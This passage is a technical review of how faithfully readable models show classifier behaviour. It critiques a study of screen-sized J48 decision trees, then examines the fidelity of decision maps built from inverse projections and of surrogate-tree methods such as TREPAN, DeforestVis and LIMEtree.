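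The Wilcoxon test ranks the losses by size, so its result barely reflects how large they were. The 58.6-point loss on letter recognition has the highest rank, 37, and the 36.7-point loss on vowel has rank 36. The p-value would be the same if the screen-sized trees had lost only 37 points on letter recognition.

AUC is even less sensitive to these losses. For letter recognition, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. Weka calculates a separate AUC for each class, treating that class as positive and all others as negative. A tree can score fairly well on the letter Q if Q is more common in some leaves than in others, even if no leaf predicts Q. The non-significant AUC result therefore does not show that a viewer would get similar predictions from the two trees.

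### The 57 cases of the labor dataset

The smallest of the 70 datasets, labor, has 57 cases. The screen-sized trees were 82.3% accurate on it, and the default trees were 80.1% accurate. The difference of 2.2 percentage points amounts to 1.25 cases.

Stiglic and colleagues report a spread of 3.1 points for each method, but this understates the uncertainty. The 20 runs divide the same 57 cases in different ways, so the spread reflects only the effect of the division. The ordinary standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 57) = 0.053, estimates how much the accuracy might differ with another sample of 57. This gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points in either direction, and more runs on the same cases would not reduce it.

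The summary test nevertheless gives the labor dataset a lot of influence, because the Wilcoxon test ranks differences in percentage points, regardless of how many cases they represent. Among the 37 general datasets where accuracy differed, the difference of 1.25 cases in labor gets rank 27. On the sick dataset, the default trees led by 0.35 points, or about 13 of 3,772 cases, and this difference gets rank 14.

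The diagrams are uncertain too. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, studies how much a tree's probabilities would vary if chance had produced different recorded answers for the same cases. In a fixed leaf with n cases, the variance of the class share is at most 1/(4n). The default labor trees had four leaves on average, or about 13 training cases per leaf, so the standard deviation of a leaf's class share could reach 14 percentage points. This assumes that the tests stay the same, but in experiments on credit data, Cavus found that changes in the tests were the main source of variation, on some datasets more than 15 times as large as the variation within leaves. A labor tree trained on another 57 cases might therefore look quite different.

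### Conclusions that do not match the tables

The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in accuracy for the screen-sized trees, but its discussion reports no statistically significant difference in predictive performance. The results show a significant loss on the general datasets and a significant gain on the biological ones. "No significant difference" is true only for AUC on the general datasets and for accuracy on those with two classes.

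Stiglic and colleagues warn that accuracy can be a poor measure when there are many classes of unequal size, so they tested the two-class datasets separately. But this problem does not explain the largest losses. The letter recognition tree misclassified 70% of letters, and that dataset has no dominant class that would distort the accuracy.

*An empirical study on hyperparameter tuning of decision trees* (Mantovani, Cerri and colleagues, 2018) repeats the abstract's version, citing the 2012 study as showing a significant increase in accuracy on both the general and the biological datasets. Its own experiment tuned J48 on 94 datasets, choosing settings by accuracy averaged over the classes so that rare classes counted equally. The tuned trees were significantly better than the default ones on 36 datasets and worse on 15, with no significant difference on 43, and most were smaller. Tuning CART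 in the same way improved accuracy on 62 datasets but usually made the trees much larger. J48's default settings seem to produce trees that are too big, and CART's seem to produce trees that are too small, so the success of smaller J48 trees is not evidence that smaller trees are better in general.

The printed tree sizes are also a problem. The average width of the screen-sized trees exceeds 1280 pixels on 19 of the 40 general datasets, 17 of the 21 protein datasets and four of the nine gene-expression datasets. For letter recognition, it is 63,344 pixels, slightly wider than the default tree. The default tree has 1,165 leaves, or about 54 pixels per leaf, but the screen-sized tree has only 13 leaves, or about 5,000 pixels per leaf, which cannot be right. The software may have recorded the width of an intermediate tree instead of the final one, in which case the final trees may have fitted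 the screen. The leaf counts are more plausible, but the tables do not establish that VTJ48 meets the limit it was designed for.

### The agreement nobody measured

Stiglic and colleagues never measured how often the small tree and the large one made the same prediction. This is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to use the small tree as a picture of the large one. Each run of cross-validation produced a prediction from both methods for every case, so they would only have had to count the matches.

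The published accuracies limit the disagreement rate, which is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum.

| Dataset | Leaves, default | Leaves, screen-sized | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, screen-sized | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anneal | 37.7 | 13.0 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% to 99.7% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 29.0 | 13.2 | 99.4% | 97.4% | 96.7% to 98.0% |
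| credit-g | 89.1 | 7.1 | 71.0% | 71.9% | 42.9% to 99.2% |
| proteins, all variables | 111.1 | 13.1 | 72.2% | 75.9% | 48.1% to 96.3% |
| letter | 1,165.0 | 12.7 | 88.0% | 29.4% | 17.4% to 41.4% |

On the anneal and chess data, both kinds of tree are nearly always right, so they must nearly always agree. The accuracies alone show that removing more than half the leaves preserves at least 96% of the predictions. For letter recognition, they show that the small tree matches the large one very poorly. For the credit applicants, the screen-sized trees have seven leaves instead of 89 and nearly the same accuracy, but judging by accuracy alone, they could change anywhere from 1% to 57% of the predictions.

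On the protein data, the more accurate tree is right about an extra 3.7% of the 1,625 proteins, so the two trees must make different predictions for at least 60 of them. The true number is probably higher. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a rule of thumb that independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, which here would be roughly a quarter of the proteins, or 400. But the rule was developed for models that differ only in their random starting point, and two trees trained on the same proteins may agree more often.

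Noise makes this problem worse while making small trees look better. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed some of the recorded answers in real datasets at random. As they reversed more answers, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees, because deep trees fitted the false answers and did worse on new cases. For 12 datasets, they also listed all the small trees with nearly the best accuracy and measured how much the trees' predictions differed. The differences tended to grow with the noise on most of the datasets and stayed about the same on two. For trees within one percentage point of the best, their upper limit for the average difference also rises, from about 22% when the best tree has an error rate of 10% to about 45% when its error rate is 30%.

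### The top rules of two protein trees

For the dataset with all the variables, Stiglic and colleagues print the five rules from each tree that cover the most proteins. A rule's error is the share of its covered training proteins that it misclassifies.

| Rank | Default tree: conditions | Proteins | Error | Screen-sized tree: conditions | Proteins | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 228 | 1.3% | 3 | 593 | 17.5% |
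| 2 | 9 | 218 | 0.9% | 2 | 287 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 53 | 5.7% | 6 | 100 | 30.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 49 | 2.0% | 5 | 99 | 21.2% |
| 5 | 14 | 47 | 2.1% | 7 | 68 | 20.6% |

The screen-sized tree's rules are much easier to read, and its top five rules cover 70.6% of the proteins, compared with 36.6% for the default tree's top five.

The two trees start the same way. The biggest rule in the screen-sized tree predicts "insoluble" for 593 proteins, those with a sequence length above 233 that meet two conditions on their composition. The default tree has a rule that begins with the same three conditions and also predicts "insoluble", but it adds six more and covers only 218 of these proteins. The other 375 end in other leaves of the default tree, and the screen-sized tree doesn't show which of them the default tree predicts to be soluble. The second rule of the screen-sized tree predicts "soluble" for 287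 shorter proteins, and the default tree's biggest rule makes the same prediction for 228 of them after three more tests. The printed rules therefore guarantee that the trees agree on 446 proteins, or 27% of the total.

The two trees probably also disagree on many proteins. The screen-sized tree's five rules misclassify 184 of the 1,147 training proteins they cover (16%), while the default tree's misclassify 10 of 595 (1.7%). If the default tree fits the rest of its training data about as well, the trees disagree on at least 14% of those 1,147 proteins. This disagreement isn't apparent from their accuracy on new proteins, which differs by 3.7 points.

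The default tree's near-perfect accuracy on the training data is mostly due to overfitting, since it gets 28% of new proteins wrong. But its extra conditions still affect its predictions.

### A readable model in its own right

Stiglic and colleagues could reply that they wanted a good, readable model that a user can get by pressing one button instead of adjusting settings by hand, and that they never set out to draw the default tree. If a laboratory uses the screen-sized tree to make its predictions, the diagram matches those predictions exactly, and its agreement with some other tree doesn't matter.

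Rudin argues more generally for this approach, based partly on work to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple one. Because the power engineers could understand the simple model, their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy overall.

The reply is good as long as the small tree replaces the large one and someone checks its accuracy first. For letter recognition, a user who presses the button gets a tidy diagram that misclassifies about seven letters in ten. The 2012 study also contains little evidence about readability. Fourteen master's students produced one-screen trees for three datasets, once by adjusting J48 themselves and once with VTJ48. Using VTJ48 was significantly faster on two datasets, but the experiment did not test whether the students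 understood the trees.

Today, there are also better ways to get a small tree for use as a model than adjusting C4.5 until the tree fits on one screen. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared the usual greedy algorithms with newer ones that search for the most accurate tree within a size limit. On 109 real datasets, the newer methods produced trees that were, on average, both smaller and more accurate. With a fixed depth limit, the greedy algorithms still failed to find the best tree even as the training set grew.

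## A two-dimensional map of a model's decisions

A decision map shows any model's predictions in a picture of fixed size, however many variables the model uses. This is attractive for neural networks and forests, which have no readable diagram.

### From cases to pixels

Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, a doctoral thesis, describes the usual procedure. It starts with a trained model f and a set of cases x:

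1. Choose a projection P, which gives each case a position P(x) on a plane. Popular methods such as t-SNE and UMAP try to keep similar cases close together.
2. Learn an inverse projection P⁻¹, which turns any position back into a full set of values. The learning algorithm, often a neural network, tries to make P⁻¹(P(x)) as close as possible to x for the known cases.
3. Colour each pixel p by the model's prediction for the artificial case P⁻¹(p):

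colour(p) = f(P⁻¹(p))

Despite its name, P⁻¹ is not a true inverse. Two different cases can have the same position, but P⁻¹ returns only one set of values for each position. Most positions have no real case, so P⁻¹ estimates their values from nearby cases.

### A tree for four exam marks

Suppose a school uses a decision tree to admit students based on their marks, from 0 to 10, in algebra, geometry, reading and writing. The tree tests algebra first. A student with an algebra mark of 5 or below gets in only if their geometry mark is above 9. A student with a higher algebra mark gets in if their reading mark is above 4 or, failing that, if their writing mark is above 7. The tree has five leaves.

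A simple map plots the average mathematics mark against the average language mark. If students usually do about equally well in related subjects, a sensible inverse projection gives both subjects the average:

P(algebra, geometry, reading, writing) = ((algebra + geometry)/2, (reading + writing)/2)

P⁻¹(u, v) = (u, u, v, v)

A student with marks 4, 8, 5 and 5 appears at position (6, 5). The artificial student for that pixel has marks 6, 6, 5 and 5, and the tree admits this student, so the pixel gets the colour for "admit". But the tree rejects the real student, whose algebra mark is too low and whose geometry mark is not above 9.

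Two of the five leaves are missing from the map because every artificial student has equal marks in algebra and geometry, and equal marks in reading and writing. Students reach one of the missing leaves with a low algebra mark and a very high geometry mark, and the other with a low reading mark and a high writing mark. A viewer would conclude that the school admits anyone who averages above 5 in mathematics and above 4 in languages. That rule is wrong for the student above, and also for one with the marks 5, 10, 2 and 2, whom the tree admits.

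The regions on this map have straight edges because the inverse projection is linear, and a flat plane either misses a leaf's box or crosses it in a single straight-edged piece. A curved inverse projection can bend these edges or split a leaf's region. Suppose that students with very high or very low language marks tend to be better at algebra than at geometry, and P⁻¹ has learned to give an algebra mark of u + (v − 5)²/10 and a geometry mark of u − (v − 5)²/10. The tree's algebra threshold of 5 then appears as the curve u = 5 − (v − 5)²/10, which bends from u = 5 in the middle of the map to u = 2.5 at the top and bottom. If the artificial algebra mark instead rises above 5, falls below it and rises above it again from left to right, a single leaf can appear as two separate regions.

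Real maps can also hide a gap between regions. In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) trained six kinds of model on three measurements of 100 iris flowers from two species. With only three variables, they could draw each model's true regions in space and compare them with the maps. The decision tree predicted one of the species in two separate regions, but of three mapping methods (DBM, SDBM and DeepView), only DBM showed two separate regions. In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2025) repeated the comparison with six methods, including DBM with a different projection, and none of the maps showed the two regions.

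Shortcuts in drawing the map can also hide small leaves. *Computing Fast and Accurate Maps for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Grosu and Telea, 2025) describes a method that saves time by first running the model only at the centres of large blocks of pixels, then subdividing blocks whose neighbours have a different prediction. On a map of a small neural network, only 8 of 65,536 pixels differed from the slow version. But the first blocks were 32 pixels wide, and the method assumes that regions are wider than that. A tree can have much narrower leaves, which could fall between the centres and be missing from the map.

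### Do the colours match the predictions?

The most direct test is to compare the model's prediction for each real case with the colour of the pixel where the case appears. This is the map's fidelity, which Wang calls data consistency:

consistency = share of cases x for which f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = f(x)

Wang also calculates "map accuracy", which compares the map's colours with the true classes. One chapter of the thesis maps a model that uses trace elements in pyrite to predict the type of mineral deposit a sample came from. The model was right for 91% of test samples and the map for 88%. Consistency was 90%, so the map showed a different class from the model's prediction for one sample in ten.

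Agreement can be far lower on harder data. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) mapped the same type of neural network on three sets of images. Their own method places cases by Shapley values, which measure how much each variable contributed to a prediction, so cases that the model treats alike should land close together.

| Images | Accuracy of the model | Agreement, standard map | Agreement, ShapDBM |
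|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 (aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The standard SVHN map consists of many tiny islands. Watkin and colleagues warn that a viewer would blame the model for these islands, although the map causes them. ShapDBM fixes most of this problem on SVHN but takes about 21 hours of computing, and its maps agree less with the model's predictions on the other two datasets. Watkin and colleagues still prefer their CIFAR-4 map because its zones are more distinct, although it matches the predictions slightly less well than the standard map. Neither CIFAR-4 map is good, since a map in a single colour would match about 25% of the predictions if the model predicted the four classes equally often.

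The widest comparison is in Wang's thesis, which tests DBM, SDBM and DeepView with four kinds of model on four real datasets: smartphone sensor readings, two sets of images and a collection of news texts. Each model was trained on 5,000 cases, which left between 2,352 and 5,000 for testing. DBM scored highest on handwritten digits, SDBM on pictures of clothing and DeepView on news texts, so no mapping method was best throughout.

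The results were more consistent across models. Random forests of 200 trees were about as accurate as the other models, but their maps agreed less with both the predictions and the true classes, especially for handwritten digits. This is probably because a forest's boundary has many small steps, so a small error in reconstructing a case can push it across one. The comparison did not include single decision trees, whose boundaries also have steps but usually fewer.

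Wang found that the maps fitted the training cases better than the test cases on all the datasets except the sensor readings, with the largest gap for DeepView. A standard t-SNE map cannot be tested on new cases, because t-SNE positions a fixed set of cases and has no rule for adding another.

Even perfect agreement tests only a small part of the map, because 5,000 cases can occupy at most 2% of the 250,000 pixels in a 500-by-500 map. For the remaining pixels, Wang suggests projecting the artificial case onto the plane, turning its new position back into a full case, and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Another check measures the distance from each artificial case to the nearest training case. DBM's maps contained some zones without any real cases, and in the sensor data one such zone was also very far from the training data, so a viewer has little reason to care about the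 model's predictions there.

### Reconstruction error and smoothness

Two other common measures assess the inverse projection without using the model. The first is the mean squared error over N real cases:

error = (1/N) × Σ ‖x − P⁻¹(P(x))‖²

For the student with the marks 4, 8, 5 and 5, the squared error is (4 − 6)² + (8 − 6)² = 8. The size of this error can be a misleading guide to whether the tree's prediction changes. If P⁻¹ changes an algebra mark of 5.1 to 4.9, the error is tiny, but the tree may change its prediction. A large error in the writing mark doesn't change the prediction for a student whose path through the tree never tests writing.

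The second measure is the gradient, which shows how quickly the artificial case changes from one position to the next:

G(u, v) = √(‖∂P⁻¹/∂u‖² + ‖∂P⁻¹/∂v‖²)

A high value of G means that neighbouring pixels represent very different cases. *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections* (2025) uses this measure for positions without real cases, because there are no correct values to compare with. However, a smooth map can still be inaccurate. On the map of exam marks, G is 2 everywhere, which is as smooth as possible, but some students get the wrong colour.

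In a 2025 study, Wang and Telea measured the error of six inverse projections on five datasets of 5,000 cases each. Two of the methods, iLAMP and RBF, reproduce every case they learned from, so their error is zero. The map therefore gives each of those cases the right colour, unless two share a position, and testing on them doesn't show how accurate the map is for new cases. On the handwritten digits, the error was 0.029 for DeepView, 0.037 for DBM and 0.053 for SDBM. It was about 619,000 for iMDS, and the reconstructed digits looked like noise.

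Methods that follow the data closely tend to produce less smooth maps. On the iris data, logistic regression separates the two species with a flat boundary, but two close-fitting methods, DeepView and iLAMP, drew it as ragged and complicated. Smoother methods drew simpler boundaries. All these maps show the same model, and each pixel has the right colour for its artificial case, so a complicated boundary on a map is weak evidence of a complicated model.

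Wang and Telea recommend DBM, SDBM or UMAP combined with RBF, because smoother maps are easier to interpret. They judged the maps by eye, partly on the expectation that the tested models' zones should be smooth. That expectation is a poor guide for decision trees, whose true boundaries have corners and steps. Wang and Telea acknowledge that a stronger ranking would require testing the maps in practical use.

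### A thin surface in a large space

The artificial students in the exam example all have equal marks in related subjects, so they form a two-dimensional sheet inside a four-dimensional space. Wang and Telea's 2024 study tested whether the artificial examples created by DBM, SDBM and DeepView also form a two-dimensional sheet on larger problems. The study used three synthetic datasets, with 10, 30 and 100 independently varying measurements, as well as the smartphone sensor readings and the handwritten digits.

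For each pixel, Wang and Telea took the artificial case and its 120 nearest neighbours among the artificial cases of the other pixels. They then counted how many directions were needed to account for 95% of the group's variation. A sheet gives a count of 2. DBM and SDBM gave exactly 2 almost everywhere, regardless of the number of variables. DeepView averaged about 2.2 and peaked at 9 near some of the sensor readings, but the high counts fell to nearly 2 when Wang and Telea zoomed in on those areas.

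One would expect this from a smooth function of two coordinates. Wang and Telea point out that other functions, such as space-filling curves, can cover a higher-dimensional space, but none of the mapping methods does this. The 2025 study reached the same conclusion for all six methods. iMDS appeared to cover more dimensions, but only because it scatters its artificial cases randomly around a plane.

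The boundary on a decision map is therefore just the line where the sheet crosses the model's real boundary. Adding pixels shows the same sheet in more detail. For future work, Wang and Telea propose aiming the sheet at important areas, such as those near the model's boundaries or where it performs poorly, or letting the viewer move it. LCIP, the later method by Wang and colleagues, lets the viewer move it. The viewer chooses a position on the map and a real case, and a slider pulls the nearby part of the sheet towards that case. Moving the slider through its range increased the measured number of dimensions from about 2 to about 3. This lets a viewer explore predictions that a fixed map leaves out, but with hundreds of variables, most of the space remains out of view.

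### Sparse and noisy data

There is little evidence on how well decision maps work on sparse data. Wang and Telea used only two real datasets and list sparsity among the properties that might change their results. In Wang's thesis, DBM failed on the news texts, which have 5,000 variables based on word frequencies. These data are sparse because most words are absent from any given text. But the dataset also has far more variables than the others, and either property could have caused the failure.

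Outliers affect some methods much more than others. In one of the LCIP experiments, the projection placed a handwritten 2 between a group of 4s and a group of 6s. At a nearby position, iLAMP and RBF produced a 2, while LCIP and NNinv, the inverse projection used in DBM, produced a 6. Wang and colleagues prefer the methods that are less sensitive to a single outlier. But a map that smooths over an unusual case may show the wrong prediction for it, which matters because unusual cases are often the ones that need explaining.

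Noise in the measurements can also move cases around the map. *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections* (2026) studied neural networks trained to imitate UMAP and t-SNE. Penalising the networks for sensitivity to small changes in the input reduced the average displacement of the points by 28% to 63%. The experiment covered two datasets and measured positions, not the colours of a decision map. To check whether displacement matters for a particular model, one can add realistic noise to the cases and count how often their colours stop matching the model's predictions.

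Label noise affects a map only indirectly. A tree grows extra leaves to fit the wrong labels, and these leaves cover small regions that the map can distort or miss.

### Flat slices through the data space

A flat slice through the data space at a chosen case avoids the need for a learned inverse projection. The simplest slice varies two variables and holds the others at that case's values. For the student with the marks 4, 8, 5 and 5, a slice through algebra and geometry shows "admit" wherever algebra is above 5, and also in a strip where algebra is lower but geometry is above 9. This strip is one of the leaves missing from the first map. The leaves appear as exact rectangles, and the viewer can see that either an algebra mark above 5 or a geometry mark above 9 would have been enough. The slice through reading and writing shows only "reject", because no change in those two marks would help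 this student.

With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 such slices, which makes 6 for the exam marks but 435 for 30 variables. Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023), in *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning*, reduce the number by tilting the slice so that several variables change together:

slice(s, t) = i + s × d₁ + t × d₂

Here i is the chosen case, and d₁ and d₂ are the two directions in which its neighbours vary most. By default, the software uses 100 neighbours. To tilt the slice towards a nearby boundary, it picks half with the same prediction as the chosen case and half with a different one. The map always shows the right colour at the chosen case. Other real cases appear as dots in the colour of their own predictions. If a dot's colour differs from the background, the slice is not a good guide to that case.

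In one example, Sohns and colleagues examined a random forest of 100 trees that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The forest wrongly classified one woman as healthy. Increasing her BMI by one would have changed the prediction to "diabetic", but increasing it by three would have changed it back. On the slice, this appears as an island covering a narrow range of values, probably a result of overfitting. The large "diabetic" region begins above a glucose level of 155 or a BMI of 47. A list of the smallest changes that alter the prediction would have included the change that leads to the island without showing how small the island was.

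Sohns and colleagues also compared their slices with curved maps made by iLAMP and a neural network on four datasets. For each case, they measured the distance to the nearest artificial case in the picture that had a different prediction. This distance was shorter for slices on all four datasets. On the diabetes data, it averaged 5.07, compared with 7.56 for iLAMP and 7.18 for the neural network. They also correlated these distances with those found by a program that searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The correlation was higher for slices on three datasets but never exceeded 0.47, and both curved maps did better on the fourth. The comparison somewhat favours slices, because each case gets its own slice while each curved map is shared by all the cases.

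A slice is flat, and flat projections separate groups of cases less well than curved ones, so different cases often overlap. Sohns and colleagues tested their software with up to 30 variables and think viewers can tell apart at most about eight classes by colour. They did not test whether people understand the slices.

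## A surrogate tree shown in place of an opaque model

A surrogate tree trained on a neural network's predictions gives the viewer rules, unlike a decision map, which can show where those predictions change. The tree's diagram describes the network only to the extent that their predictions match (the tree's fidelity), and high fidelity can require a very large tree.

### How TREPAN questions a network

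TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, uses the network as an oracle, a source that can label any case on request. In ordinary tree learning, fewer training cases reach each node as the tree grows, so the lowest tests are based on very few cases. TREPAN avoids this by using at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. If only 10 of a bank's 200 applicants reach a node, it generates at least 990 artificial applicants who would also reach it and uses the network to label them.

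TREPAN creates an artificial case by drawing a value for each variable from that variable's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node. At a node for incomes up to 30, every artificial applicant has an income in that range. Apart from these conditions, TREPAN draws each variable independently of the others, so it may choose tests that matter mainly for applicants with combinations of values that rarely occur in real people.

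TREPAN also grows its tree in an unusual order. It always expands the node where a further test could improve fidelity most, which it judges by

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach is the share of cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. Suppose the bank's tree T is the opaque model and TREPAN has so far built R, the tree with a single test on income. R's "refuse" leaf receives 40% of applicants and has a fidelity of 62.5%, so its priority is 0.4 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.15. The "accept" leaf's priority is 0.05. TREPAN would therefore expand the "refuse" leaf first, and a test on debt there would remove three-quarters of the disagreement between R and T.

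TREPAN turns a node into a leaf once there is high confidence that nearly all the cases there get the same prediction (in the experiments, 95% confidence that at least 95% of them do). The user can also limit the number of tests. Each test may be "m-of-n", such as "at least two of these three: income above 30, age above 21, debt up to 10". One such test can replace several ordinary ones, but it is harder to read.

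Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets with a limit of 15 tests per tree. They measured accuracy and fidelity on test cases and trained C4.5 trees on the true answers for comparison.

| Dataset | Cases | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, TREPAN | Fidelity, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
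| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The first three datasets show again that a gap in accuracy is a poor measure of how often two models agree. The TREPAN tree was 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the network on all three, but the two disagreed on 5.9% of the heart disease examples and 14.3% of the promoter examples. The promoter disagreements covered roughly 67 DNA sequences. The network was right about approximately 40 of them and the tree about the rest.

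The TREPAN trees had 9 to 12 tests on average, compared with 11 to 155 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik use such counts to argue that their trees are as comprehensible as C4.5's, but they did not test this on people. Their later study, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, applied TREPAN to a network that predicts the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the extracted tree was as accurate as the network. Exchange rates are very noisy, so two models can easily have the same accuracy while making different forecasts.

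### Fidelity and tree depth

More recent tools let the viewer choose the surrogate's size. Di Castro and Bertini's *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (2019) describes an interactive display that trains a tree on the predictions of any classifier. They tested it on six datasets with five kinds of model: nearest neighbours, linear discriminant analysis, a neural network, AdaBoost and a support vector machine. The table shows the fidelity they report for three of these models on FICO, a credit-risk dataset, with the number of nodes in brackets.

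| Maximum depth | Nearest neighbours | Linear discriminant analysis | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.0% (111) | 95.4% (113) | 94.2% (101) |
| 8 | 97.6% (235) | 98.8% (221) | 97.7% (203) |
| 10 | 99.6% (337) | 99.8% (259) | 99.3% (291) |
| 12 to 14, as needed | 100% (353) | 100% (271) | 100% (325) |

Going from about 95% to 100% makes the trees two to three times as large, and even the smallest has about 100 nodes. The size of a surrogate tree is also a poor guide to the complexity of the original model. Linear discriminant analysis is a very simple method that separates the classes with flat boundaries, but its surrogate tree needs 271 nodes here because a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps.

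Di Castro and Bertini report 100% fidelity but do not mention testing it on separate cases. If they used the training cases, a deep enough tree was bound to reach 100%, because it can keep splitting until every leaf contains only cases with the same prediction. Such a tree may still disagree with the original model about new applicants.

The display draws each node as a pie chart and lists the leaves as rules in a table, each with its own fidelity. Clicking on a node collapses everything below it into a leaf, and the overall fidelity updates immediately. Viewers can therefore see how much fidelity each simplification loses and which rules to distrust.

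Five people aged 25 to 35 with extensive machine-learning experience took part in the user study. In training on a small dataset about iris flowers, all five correctly answered the questions about reading the rules. They then explored the FICO data and described the model. Two spent almost an hour on this and drew many conclusions about how the variables related to the predictions, and one spotted many outliers. The study shows that experts can operate the display, but it had no comparison group, and Di Castro and Bertini do not report checking whether the participants' conclusions were true of the original model.

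In later work from Bertini's group, *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single surrogate tree with a set of rules. The method trains a random forest on the original model's predictions, keeps only the rules that reach a minimum fidelity, and selects a small set that covers as many cases as possible. The paper compares this with a single surrogate tree on ten datasets, requiring a fidelity of at least 85% for each rule. For most of the two-class datasets, the rule sets covered all the cases with no more than two conditions per rule. The single tree needed longer rules to cover as much, because all its rules have to start with the same test. However, the rule sets usually contained more rules. Rules from different trees can also overlap, so the same case may match two rules with opposite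 predictions.

Setting a minimum fidelity allows a display to leave a case unexplained instead of explaining it badly. As Yuan and colleagues raised the minimum towards 90%, coverage (the share of cases explained) fell sharply on all ten datasets. In a separate study, 24 student volunteers correctly answered almost all the questions about the researchers' new display, but the questions tested whether they could read the rules, not whether they could predict the original model's output.

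### Many one-question trees

Another way to avoid deep trees is to show several very shallow ones. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *DeforestVis*, build surrogates from decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. AdaBoost trains the stumps one after another, and each new stump concentrates on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. The surrogate's prediction is a weighted vote, in which a stump with error rate e has the weight

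α = log((1 − e) / e)

A stump that is wrong on 10% of cases has a weight of 2.2, and one that is wrong on 30% has a weight of 0.85, so the first outvotes two of the second kind. A stump that is wrong half the time has no influence.

The software trains 50 surrogates with more and more stumps and plots their fidelity, so the user can pick one. The original model in the examples is an Explainable Boosting Machine.

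| Dataset | Cases | Stumps | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 3 | above 97% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 11 | 100% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | above 90% |
| Diabetes | 768 | many more (the 41st surrogate) | about 96% |

Fidelity depends on the data as well as on the number of stumps. Three questions are nearly enough to reproduce the breast cancer model's predictions, while dozens of surrogates with increasing numbers of stumps never exceed about 96% fidelity to the diabetes model. These figures come from the training cases, so fidelity on new patients may be lower. Fidelity also depends on the original model. An Explainable Boosting Machine mostly adds up separate contributions from each variable, as a vote of stumps does, so it is easier to imitate than a model that relies on combinations of variables. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues say they chose the Explainable Boosting Machine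 because it produced fewer rules than random forests and other alternatives.

Each stump is easy to read, but their combined vote may be hard to work out. If one of three stumps outvotes the other two, the surrogate amounts to a single question. Otherwise any two outvote the third, which is TREPAN's "at least two of these three", a rule that an ordinary tree would need up to six leaves to express. With more stumps, the sum becomes hard to do mentally. In the diabetes example, six stumps test insulin. Three of them favour diabetes and three oppose it, and the one with the largest weight is evenly divided on one side of its threshold. Looking at any one of the six alone would give a viewer the wrong idea of how the surrogate uses insulin, so the software also adds up the stumps for each variable in a bar chart.

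Users can also move a stump's threshold. In the breast cancer example, the user raises one from 0.15 to 0.25 because many benign tumours lie between the two values. The user bases this change on the true diagnoses rather than the original model's predictions, so it may make the surrogate more accurate but less faithful to the original. That is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the original, as the analyst in the diabetes example intends. If the original stays in use, the user should recalculate fidelity after every change.

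Five experts saw the software in interviews of about 90 minutes each. They liked it, though two said it took considerable effort to learn. The experts had no specific task to complete, so the interviews provide opinions about the display but no evidence that it improves understanding of a model.

### Leaves that repeat the original's output

A surrogate can also be small and faithful if it covers less. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, in which narrowing a surrogate from the whole data space to the neighbourhood of one case makes high fidelity easier to reach. LIMEtree narrows the surrogate enough that it can guarantee full fidelity. The method first appeared in *LIMEtree* (2020), and the journal version, *LIMETREE* (2025), tests it on images and tables.

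Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat, a dog and a ball. LIMEtree divides the photograph into three patches, one for each object, and blacks them out in every combination, giving 2³ = 8 versions. It describes each version with ones and zeros, such as 1, 0, 1 if only the dog is covered. It then runs the network on the versions and trains a tree to predict the network's probabilities from the ones and zeros. A single tree can cover several classes, such as "tabby cat" and "tennis ball", so the explanations for different classes cannot contradict each other.

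An ordinary tree of this kind gives each leaf the average of the network's outputs for the versions that reach it. LIMEtree can then overwrite these averages:

1. For each leaf, find the version that reaches it with the fewest patches covered.
2. Run the network on that version.
3. Replace the leaf's probabilities with the network's output.

Suppose one leaf contains the four versions in which the cat is covered. The network's probability of "tabby cat" is 0.20 if only the cat is covered, and 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02 if the dog, the ball or both are covered too. The leaf's value starts as the average, 0.07. Overwriting changes it to 0.20, the network's output when only the cat is covered, so the rule "if the cat is covered, the probability is 0.20" is now correct for the smallest change that leads to the leaf.

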